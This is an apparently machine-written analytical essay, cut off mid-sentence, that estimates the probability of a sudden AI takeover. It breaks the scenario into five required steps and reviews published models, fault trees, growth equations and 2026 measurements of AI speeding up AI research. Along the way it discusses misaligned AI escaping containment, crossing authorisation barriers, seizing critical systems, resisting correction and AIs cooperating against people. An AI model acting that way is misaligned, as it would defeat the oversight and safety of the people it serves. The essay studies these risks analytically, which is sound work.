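# How likely is a sudden AI takeover? The required steps and their joint probability

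## What would have to be true for an AI to seize power suddenly?

A fast takeover is a scenario in which a misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) gains lasting control over humanity within days to months of a sudden rise in its abilities. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want. The idea has roots in the 1950s and took roughly its present form around 2008. The scenario has several parts, so its probability depends on how likely each part is and how the parts affect one another. People who have thought hard about the scenario disagree about nearly all of these parts.

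In the usual scenario, a company builds an AI system that is about as good as its own researchers at designing AI, and puts it to work on its successor. Within a few weeks, the resulting system is far more capable than any person or other AI. Its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. The people in charge fail to notice, or act too late. The system then takes power and keeps it by some means that nobody can counter, perhaps a new weapon or control of critical networks.

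### The five links

That story contains five claims, and a fast takeover needs every one of them to be true.

1. *Sudden jump.* AI abilities rise from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months. This fails if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, or if progress has to wait for physical experiments that intelligence cannot hurry, the bottleneck that Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, stresses.
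2. *Single leading system.* One system ends up far ahead of all other AIs and their owners. This fails if rivals keep pace, whether by copying the leader or by finding the same methods themselves.
3. *Misaligned goals.* The leading system wants something that conflicts with what its makers or humanity want. This fails if developers manage to give it safe goals.
4. *Failed response.* Nobody stops the system in time. This fails if its developers confine it, or if other AIs hold it in check, two of the safeguards that Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, consider.
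5. *Decisive move.* The system seizes power in one stroke and holds on to it. This fails if its advantage is too small to beat all opposition, or if something convinces it that the attempt would not pay.

### Where the picture comes from

The statistician I. J. Good described the first step in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He reasoned that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and he thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good returned to the idea six years later in a passage that Luuk treats as canonical. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, he argued, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence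 explosion" would leave human intelligence "far behind". Neither passage gives a timescale or describes one machine overpowering the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, worked from the premise that once self-improvement passes a critical point, it reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less" (Yudkowsky, 2008, a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*). *Hard Takeoff*, his blog post from the same year, shows the reasoning more clearly through an analogy with bonds. Someone who holds a bond and spends the interest gains a fixed amount each year, so total gains grow linearly, y = mt. If they buy more bonds with the interest instead, dy/dt = my, and their wealth grows exponentially. Human researchers improving AI resemble the first investor because their brains stay the same, while an AI improving itself resembles the second. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to peter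 out quickly or to go "FOOM", since only a finely tuned rate of diminishing returns would produce gradual growth.

The post also gives reasons a jump could happen without the loop. A slowly improving AI might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and gain thousands of times more hardware. Or a final design change might turn a mediocre mind into a powerful one, as perhaps happened between chimpanzees and humans, though Yudkowsky called that evidence only a light suggestion.

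A reader objected under the post that the equation dy/dt = my sets no threshold between fast and slow growth, which seems right, though limited. The doubling time is about 0.69/m, which could be an hour or thirty years depending on m, and the bond analogy doesn't determine m. Yudkowsky did not claim to be able to calculate the path and made only a qualitative prediction.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky through 2008, described the starkest version of the scenario in *What Core Argument?* (Hanson 2008), in which a single AI grows in about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson guessed that this meant some sixty doublings of capability, or about one every three hours, and thought very few specialists would accept such a rate. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He said the AI might need years to reach the critical point, then two to six orders of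 magnitude of improvement to reach advanced nanotechnology, with more growth after that. In a follow-up post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he added that the argument would still hold even if the explosive phase took two years.

Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. The slower version requires a less sudden jump but a much greater failure to respond, and a two-year rise is too slow to count as a fast takeover as defined here.

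Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the debate most of its current vocabulary. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, used "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom's basic equation is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

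where optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first people supply most of the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work drives most of its further progress, so effort grows along with ability. If recalcitrance stays level or falls, growth accelerates. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and a slow one possible.

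Much depends on how near the crossover is. In *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, Katja Grace (2014) used Google to illustrate the feedback loop. Suppose Google makes web searches 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast, which is far too weak a feedback loop to set off an explosion. Grace laid out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and did not think it held. She found one step most open to dispute, the claim that rapid progress before the crossover means either that growth will be explosive or that the crossover is near. Current AI does a far larger share of AI research than web search ever did, so the loop is stronger now than in the Google example, but that doesn't show it is strong enough to set off an explosion.

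Bostrom's other lasting contribution is the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition. This is a demanding standard. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget whose productivity rises 10,000-fold. Its output would equal that of a ten-trillion-dollar economy, still a modest fraction of the world's. After only a 1,000-fold rise, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if change was slower.

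### Discontinuity, fast growth and a lead over rivals

People who argue about "fast takeoff" often mean different things by it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the terms, lists more than ten meanings. Three of the underlying ideas matter here, and each can hold without the others.

A discontinuity is a rise in capability far above the earlier trend. Grace measures its size in years of past progress. If a test score has doubled every year, and a system released tomorrow scores sixteen times as high as today's best, the discontinuity is four years. The measure depends on which trend one extrapolates. A person who knew only the economic growth of the 1700s would have counted much of the 1800s as a discontinuity.

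Growth can also be extremely fast without a sudden jump. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes fast continuous takeoff in its textbook as growth whose rate keeps rising. The doubling time might shrink smoothly from a year to six months to three, and keep shrinking until doublings take days. The word "slow" is misleading here. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate, and the one-year doubling would come after that. One essay on the subject is therefore titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.

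Fast progress does not by itself give one project a large lead, because its rivals may be moving quickly too. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months, yet he doubts that any one project would outstrip everyone else. Faster progress does, however, widen the capability gap that a given head start produces. If capability doubles every year, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 1.4 times as capable; if it doubles every month, the same head start makes the project 64 times as capable, provided that the rival cannot catch up by copying or theft.

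The sudden jump requires AI capabilities to grow faster than people can react, through either a discontinuity or very steep continuous growth. Neither implies that a single system would be ahead of the others.

### How the probabilities combine

Suppose it snows on 5% of working days, and a commuter's train runs late on 10% of all working days but on 70% of snowy ones. The chance of both snow and a late train on a given working day is 5% × 70% = 3.5%. Multiplying 5% by 10% would give 0.5%, one-seventh of the correct figure, because snow delays trains.

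The 70% is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. The usual notation is P(B|A), "the probability of B given A". For three events the chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

and each further event adds one more factor, conditional on everything before it. For a fast takeover, the third factor is therefore the probability of misaligned goals in a world where a sudden jump has already happened and one system already leads. That may differ a good deal from the probability that AI systems in general turn out misaligned. The rule itself is exact and does not assume that the links are independent. The difficulty lies in estimating the factors, and critics charge that people who multiply in this way tend to end up too low.

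The joint probability can be low even when each step is likely. If each of the five steps has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the joint probability is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. At 80% each it is 33%, and at 50% each it is 3%. Anyone who thinks a sudden takeover is more likely than not must therefore give the steps an average probability above about 87% (using the geometric mean).

A joint probability also doesn't show which premises a person doubts. Four premises at 90% and one at 5% multiply to about 3%, and so do five at 50%, so someone who strongly doubts one premise and someone who is unsure about all five can report the same number.

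An outcome is conjunctive if it needs every listed condition and disjunctive if it needs only one of them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, gives two bounds: a conjunctive outcome can be no more probable than its least probable condition, and a disjunctive outcome can be no less probable than its most probable one. Many real risks mix the two. Fast takeover is conjunctive, but humanity losing control to misaligned AI is disjunctive, because it could also happen over years with no sudden seizure. If, for illustration, fast takeover had a probability of 3% and such gradual routes 10%, the probability of losing control either way would be 13%. A low probability for the five links together therefore doesn't imply a low probability of AI takeover overall.

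### What an estimate has to specify

A probability of "AI catastrophe" means little unless its author defines catastrophe, because takeover and extinction are different events. For their model, Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not itself a catastrophe, and that one occurs only if the AI then uses its advantage to cause it. They call this assumption contestable, and many people would consider permanent loss of control a catastrophe. Someone who gives takeover a 10% chance, and extinction a 50% chance if takeover happens, should report a 10% chance of catastrophe if takeover counts and 5% if only extinction does.

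The probability of a sudden takeover depends on two time limits. The first is how short the interval must be for a takeover to count as fast. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts days at most and Luuk's "fast" allows up to a couple of weeks, whereas *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, envisages decades of progress in years or months. The second is the date by which the takeover must happen. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over ten years and 39% over fifty, so a forecast for 2035 and a forecast for the whole century can differ widely even if they assume the same annual risk.

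The probability of a takeover also depends on whether anything slows or stops AI development. The reference entry *Intelligence explosion* lists the premises of the philosopher David Chalmers's argument for superintelligence: there will be AI, then AI beyond the human level, then AI far beyond that. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents the step. A war could prevent it, or a decision by developers or governments to slow down. Some estimates assume that no such event happens, and others include the chance that one does. A forecaster might put takeover at 20% if developers press on and 5% if they slow down, and think it 60% likely that they press on. The forecaster's overall estimate would then be 14%, but their answer would be 20% if they were asked about the risk on the present course.

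## How do published models lay out the steps?

Risk analysts used fault trees to combine steps long before anyone applied the method to AI. A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the "top event", and works backwards to the combinations of failures that would cause it. The method comes from the nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. An event tree starts from an initiating event and moves forwards, branching wherever a safeguard either works or fails.

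Logic gates connect the steps in a fault tree. An AND gate marks a conjunctive event, which happens only if everything below it happens, and an OR gate marks a disjunctive event, which needs only one of the things below it. Suppose a cellar floods if water gets in and the pump fails, and water can get in through heavy rain or a burst pipe. If the yearly chance is 10% for the rain and 2% for the pipe, and the two are independent, the chance of water getting in (the OR gate) is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8%. Combining that with a 5% chance of pump failure (the AND gate) makes the chance of a flood about 0.6%. As with the snow and the late trains, 5% is too low for rainy days if storms also cut the pump's power.

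### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

The top event in Barrett and Baum's model is a global catastrophe caused by one or more superintelligent AIs. It requires an AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then to act unsafely. Each of these requires three conditions to hold.

For the decisive advantage:

- An AI can in principle become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build a "seed" AI that is able to start the process.
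- Containment fails.

For the unsafe action:

- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

The OR gates are lower in the tree. The seed could be a new design, an emulation of a whole human brain or something else. Takeoff could be hard, leaving people no time to intervene, or soft, and either kind could come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. A superintelligence could be loose because nobody tried to contain it or because it escaped. The top event therefore doesn't require a sudden jump, since it could still happen through a soft takeoff if a hard one were impossible.

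Gates are easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, and then restate the point with *and*. Only *and* fits their scenario, in which an AI must first become superintelligent and then escape. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50% chance, an AND gate gives 25% and an OR gate gives 75%, so using the wrong gate would triple the answer.

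In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum did not know which gate was right, so they drew one marked "AND/OR?". Developers could try to make an AI's goals safe before launch, during takeoff, or both. Catastrophe requires both attempts to fail if success at either stage is enough, but only one to fail if safety needs both. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate its own probability, which treats the structure of the model as uncertain along with its inputs. They also note that a hard takeoff may leave no time for the second attempt, so the right gate may depend on what happens elsewhere in the tree.

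Barrett and Baum assigned no numbers. A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, tried some out, using a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They set three of the six conditions to 100% for convenience and estimated the other three from each man's arguments:

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position |
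|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% |
| Product | 51% | 10% |

Baum and colleagues weighted the two positions themselves and got about 25%. They say they made these estimates with little effort and that some could be off by orders of magnitude. They also concede that a seed AI is far from certain, so setting that condition to 100% probably made the result too high. I read the table as a demonstration of the method rather than a forecast.

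### Luuk's chain

Luuk's chain is closer to the fast scenario because it puts time limits on the steps:

- **T1.** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2.** It already has access to the knowledge that a catastrophe requires (T2a), or it does not (T2b).
- **T3.** If it does not, it acquires that knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- **T4.** It turns knowledge into control of critical systems quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
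- **T5.** Sufficient knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
- **T6.** It misuses that ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

Luuk's Proposition 1 combines them, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

T1 ∧ (T2a ∨ (T2b ∧ T3a)) ∧ T4a ∧ T5 ∧ T6a ⇒ fast catastrophic supremacy

Two parts of this conjunction lower its probability less than its length suggests. T5 follows almost by definition, and Luuk allows no extra time for it. The bracket offers two ways to have the knowledge in time. If there is a 20% chance that existing knowledge is enough, and otherwise a 30% chance of getting the rest quickly, the bracket has a probability of 20% + 80% × 30% = 44%. Most of the doubt is then about whether a superintelligent agent exists, whether it can gain control quickly and whether it would misuse that control. Luuk sets the last question aside and asks how feasible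 rapid escalation is if the agent does intend misuse.

Luuk also describes the conditions as sufficient but not necessary for a fast catastrophe. For instance, a runaway experiment could cause one that nobody intended. The probability that all the conditions hold is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a fast catastrophe.

Three routes follow from the proposition. In the first, a system capable of catastrophe already exists behind a narrow authorisation boundary, and the agent only has to cross it. In the second, everything decisive is digital, so the agent can learn and gain control at computer speed. The third requires new physical technology, and Luuk argues that experiments are too slow for this route to be fast.

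### Luuk's simulation

Luuk tested how much intelligence speeds up discovery by simulating an agent that searches a space of 100 dimensions, each standing for a hypothesis about the world. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and most scenarios include many duds. An agent of intelligence β, a number between 0 and 1, picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. Each test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. Luuk ran six scenarios at five levels of intelligence, 100 times each, for 3,000 runs in all.

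If a share r of the pool is productive, the agent's chance of picking a productive hypothesis is β + (1 − β)r. The speedup of a more intelligent agent over a less intelligent one is the ratio of their chances:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

Luuk sets the intelligence level β at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for a regular one. If half the pool is productive, the speedup is 1.7, and if 5% is productive, it is 6.2. As the productive share r approaches zero, the speedup approaches the ratio of the two intelligence levels, 0.9/0.1 = 9. It cannot exceed that ratio, however hard the problem is.

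In the digital scenario without safeguards, the regular agent needed about 90 time units and the superintelligent one 10.5, a speedup of 8.6. Luuk then added ten authorisation barriers, each taking 20 times as long as an ordinary test, at the hypotheses on which most others depended. The times rose to 146 and 51.5, and the speedup fell to 2.8. The barriers slowed the regular agent only 1.6-fold but the superintelligent one almost fivefold, because it had been wasting so little time before. In the physical scenario, barriers reduced the speedup from 8.9 to 5.5.

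The cap follows directly from Luuk's assumption that intelligence affects which hypothesis an agent tests but never how long the test takes. If the superintelligent agent could also run each test ten times as fast, the limit would be 90 instead of 9. The same assumption produces the floor on physical progress. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one, which mostly reflects the hundredfold difference in test times. The barrier result also assumes that no agent can shorten or avoid the wait. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's "strongest structural commitment" and grants that better instruments could make later tests much faster.

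The figure of 9 also depends on rating the regular agent at 0.1. Against an almost random agent, rated 0.0009, the cap is 1,000, and the measured speedup in the digital scenario without barriers was 77.

The finding that intelligence helps more when there are more duds does not depend on the fixed test time. But a small speedup is not necessarily reassuring, because a fast takeover depends on the absolute time. With no added duds and 70% of the knowledge already in place, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as the regular one, yet it finished in 12 steps. The simulation's units don't correspond to days or weeks. I think the simulation supports Luuk's case for authorisation barriers, provided the barriers hold, but is little help in estimating the probability of any link.

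### A tree with two branches to catastrophe

Economists have drawn the steps differently. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a probability tree with four questions. Does AI arrive that can do every economically valuable task better than people (p₁)? Does it take over the main decisions (p₂)? Are its goals misaligned (p₃)? If they start out aligned, is the AI non-corrigible, meaning that it cannot or will not correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong (p₄)? Their formula adds two branches:

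p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is 50%, the misaligned branch contributes 12.5% and the non-corrigible branch 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. This is three times the 6% that a simple chain of four 50% steps would give, because an AI that starts with good goals can still end in catastrophe, perhaps much later. Growiec and Prettner present their numbers only as illustrations and knew of no expert estimates of the four probabilities.

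This tree puts takeover before misalignment, so p₃ is the chance that an AI is misaligned *given that it has taken over*. If misaligned AIs are more likely than aligned ones to take over, p₃ is higher than the chance that a newly built AI is misaligned. Takeover in this tree need not involve force. Companies and governments might hand over decisions to AI because rivals that did so were pulling ahead.

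### An argument without a single leader

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical version of the argument that AI will end in ruin. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, replied with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. It concerns AI that can reason about the hard sciences at least as well as people, and has five premises:

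1. Such AIs, if they understand their situation and don't value human survival, will want to kill everyone if they can.
2. They won't value human survival.
3. Developers will soon make them capable enough to do it.
4. If premises 1 to 3 hold and no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is likely, ruin is very likely.
5. No such breakthrough is likely to come in time.

The first three premises are each a "strong default". One could accept all three and still reject premise 4, because their joint probability may be too low. For example, multiplying three probabilities of 80% gives 51%, which falls short of "very likely". Bensinger anticipated this objection and offered either to switch to probabilities or to stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. The stipulation would protect premise 4 but make the first three harder to defend.

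The argument doesn't assume that one system is ahead of the others. Bensinger expects the technology to spread within months or years to many developers, including careless ones. He doubts that many such AIs will exist before one can destroy the world, but thinks the risk would be barely lower if they did. He argues that AIs that don't value human survival would have no reason to stop another from killing everyone, and would cooperate if none could do it alone. The argument doesn't assume a sudden jump in capability either. Bensinger allows five years for the catastrophe, though he thinks it could come within months, and he treats rapid gains in capability mainly as a reason to expect governments to respond badly.

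### Setting the models against the five links

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists four ways for humanity to survive: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, powerful AIs have goals that stop them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so the model multiplies the probabilities that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

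| Model | Sudden jump | Single leading system | Misaligned goals | Failed response | Decisive move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Optional (hard or soft takeoff) | Omitted; one or more AIs | Separate; humans and the AI both fail to make its goals safe | Merged into "containment fails" | Partly merged into "containment fails"; deterrence is separate |
| Luuk | Omitted; superintelligence already exists | Omitted | Merged into fast misuse (T6a) | Merged into fast control (T4a) | Spread over T4a to T6a |
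| Growiec and Prettner | Omitted; only arrival counts | Omitted | Separate, with a second branch for goals that go wrong later | Merged into takeover | Merged into takeover, which may be voluntary |
| Bensinger | Omitted; five-year window | Omitted; many developers expected | Split between premises 1 and 2 | Partly covered by premise 5 | Partly covered by premise 3 |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Omitted; AI need only become powerful | Omitted | Separate | Split into failed ban and failed oversight | Assumed once every safeguard fails |

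None of the five models requires a single leading system, and only Barrett and Baum's includes a sudden jump, as one of two options. The models' totals therefore can't serve as probabilities of a sudden takeover. Leaving a step out of the calculation is equivalent to setting its probability to 100%. Suppose someone uses one of these models and puts catastrophe at 20%. If they also think that 30% of those catastrophes would follow a sudden jump, and that one system would be far ahead in half of those cases, their probability of a sudden takeover by a single leading system is at most 3%.

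Cappelen and colleagues also measure a different outcome, destruction, over a few thousand years. They don't count AI political control as destruction if the AIs leave people free to run their own lives. That could be a very sudden takeover under the definition used here.

Leonard Dung, in a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, argues that a list of routes to catastrophe gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because it may miss some routes, while a list of routes to survival gives an upper bound for the same reason. Adding a category for "everything else" doesn't help much, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung's example of an overlooked route to survival is a world with many superhuman AIs, most of them perhaps misaligned, in which each stops the others from taking control. Humanity survives there even though nobody oversaw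 the AIs in the usual sense. Bensinger expects such AIs to cooperate against us or stand aside, so his argument doesn't require a single leading system, whereas in Dung's example the lack of one could save us.

The joint probability depends on how the steps relate to one another as well as on which steps are chosen. If four safeguards each fail half the time, independently, the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that because of how the safeguards relate to one another, someone with no idea how reliable they are should settle on a higher probability than might at first seem right. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject using a single multiplication for all AI risk, because a factor such as autonomy matters greatly when an AI acts alone and much less when a person misuses the AI. They analyse each pathway separately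 and give no overall probability.

Dividing the same argument into a different number of steps can also show whether that number affects the answer. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith restated a six-premise argument in three premises and got about 5%. He doubted that this removed much bias, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

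## How likely is a sudden jump, and would it leave one system in front?

The models in the previous section mostly leave out the sudden jump and the single leading system, so probabilities for these two steps have to come from other sources. Evidence on the jump comes from historical comparisons, surveys, growth models and, since 2026, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Nearly all of it concerns something a little different from a rise to far beyond human level within days to months. There are hardly any numerical estimates for the single leading system.

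### History and surveys

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities. It found ten events that each moved some measure forward by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first atomic bombs, for example, released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier bombs. So very large jumps do happen, but the ten events don't give a rate that applies to AI, because the group looked for striking cases and counted a break in any single measure. The count also leaves out steep continuous growth.

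The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) cites a 2016 survey of researchers who published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. More than half gave a probability above 40% to a weakened version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, and preliminary results from a 2022 survey were similar. A sudden jump would take only days to months, so a respondent who gave 10% for two years should give it a lower probability. I give their 10% figure little weight now, because they answered before AI did any appreciable share of AI research.

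### Whether each doubling comes faster than the last

Forethought's estimates concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. "Software" covers algorithms, data and training methods, and its quality is how much capability it gets from a given set of chips. The outcome depends mainly on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

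Reaching software quality S then takes a total effort proportional to S^(1/r). Once AIs do the research, better software also means more effort per day, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. If daily effort is proportional to S, then

time for the next doubling ∝ S^(1/r) / S = S^(1/r − 1)

and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, the doublings are evenly spaced and growth is exponential. Above 1 they come faster and faster, and below 1 the process slows down. The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took one month.

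| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 54 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |

Self-reinforcing growth is therefore not necessarily sudden, because the starting speed matters as much as r does. If r were 1.2 and the first doubling took six months instead of one, the same thousandfold improvement would take more than three years.

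*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 Forethought paper, lets r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. It gives about a 60% chance of a software explosion that packs more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of one that packs in more than ten. Both figures assume AI has already automated AI research. The 20% figure is closer to the chance of a sudden jump as defined here, since three years of ordinary progress might not carry AI far beyond human level.

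The model also assumes a limit on how good software can get. In the discussion under the paper, its author granted that the range for that limit should be much wider, which would raise the probability of very large explosions. Widening the range affects how far an explosion goes more than whether one starts.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, states the condition more generally. Acceleration sustains itself if, with outside inputs held fixed, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises with its level. They estimate that this efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or one doubling about every nine months. Developers were spending more on research throughout that period, so the record doesn't show whether acceleration would have sustained itself without the added spending. Studies of the historical data find that better algorithms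 alone would not have sustained it. The case for an explosion depends on the extra feedback from AIs doing the research.

### The supply of chips

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research chips^0.45

With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the labour multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Ten times the labour multiplies it by about 3.5.

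In the doubling formula above, daily effort would then grow as S^0.55 instead of S, and the doublings would get shorter only if r exceeded 1/0.55, about 1.8. At Forethought's middle value of 1.2, each doubling would take longer than the last. This penalty applies only if r measures the return to labour and experiments together. An estimate of r for labour alone may already include it, so people who compare values of r need to check which return each one measures.

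Developers can get around the shortage by buying more chips, but that takes time and turns a software explosion into a slower process. Alternatively, the AIs can learn to get more out of each experiment, which would let them make more progress with the existing chips.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that AI may reach human level, but he disputes the strong claim that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five reasons for doubt.

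The first is that such growth would be extraordinary, so its advocates need extraordinary evidence, and Thorstad finds theirs thin. He complains that Chalmers defended the idea that smarter designers build proportionately smarter systems with one example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. That example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom's steepest growth curve depends on recalcitrance falling as intelligence rises, which he supports with Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity. But that inference depends on research effort staying constant, and chipmakers were spending far more on research as time went on.

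Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took ever more effort, and research productivity fell eighteenfold. The usual reply is that r already accounts for this. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that each improvement can take more work while progress still speeds up in calendar time, as long as the available work grows faster than the work required. Moore's law, for example, held steady despite falling productivity. I think this reply answers the claim that ideas get harder to find, taken on its own, but it is weaker if r falls as the easy discoveries run out. A value of 1.2 measured today might then drop below 1 long before AI is far beyond us.

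Bottlenecks can also limit how much progress speeds up. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. This limit is an obstacle to a jump within days, but less of one to a jump within a year, because progress at ten times the usual rate would fit a decade's worth into that year.

The fourth reason is that chips need energy, materials and factories, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms. A software explosion on existing chips avoids most of these constraints at first. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that AI's effective computing power could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Such estimates are very speculative, but even a small fraction of that growth would be enough for a takeover.

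Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. How slow the growth looks depends partly on the scale, though. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither scale measures what the extra ability would let an AI do, which is what matters for a takeover.

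Together, these objections count heavily against growth over many orders of magnitude, but less against a shorter burst, which may be enough for a fast takeover.

### What researchers measured in 2026

Thorstad wrote when there was little direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research, but there is more now. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. According to Ben Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to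 further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and once he counts those chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. That matters for a sudden jump because a company can't enlarge its data centres in a few weeks.

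A doubled pace is also far from a jump, since packing ten years of progress into three months would take forty times the earlier pace. But Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the speed-up compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects a slower start. He thinks that within a year of a system perhaps called GPT-7 or GPT-8, AI could make as much progress as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so the speed-up would be roughly sixfold.

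*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of the loop, the ability to get more out of each experiment. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. A model scored 2 if it took 20 hours to match the final result that the best expert reached in 40.

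Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' scores had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Other results in the same study are less dramatic:

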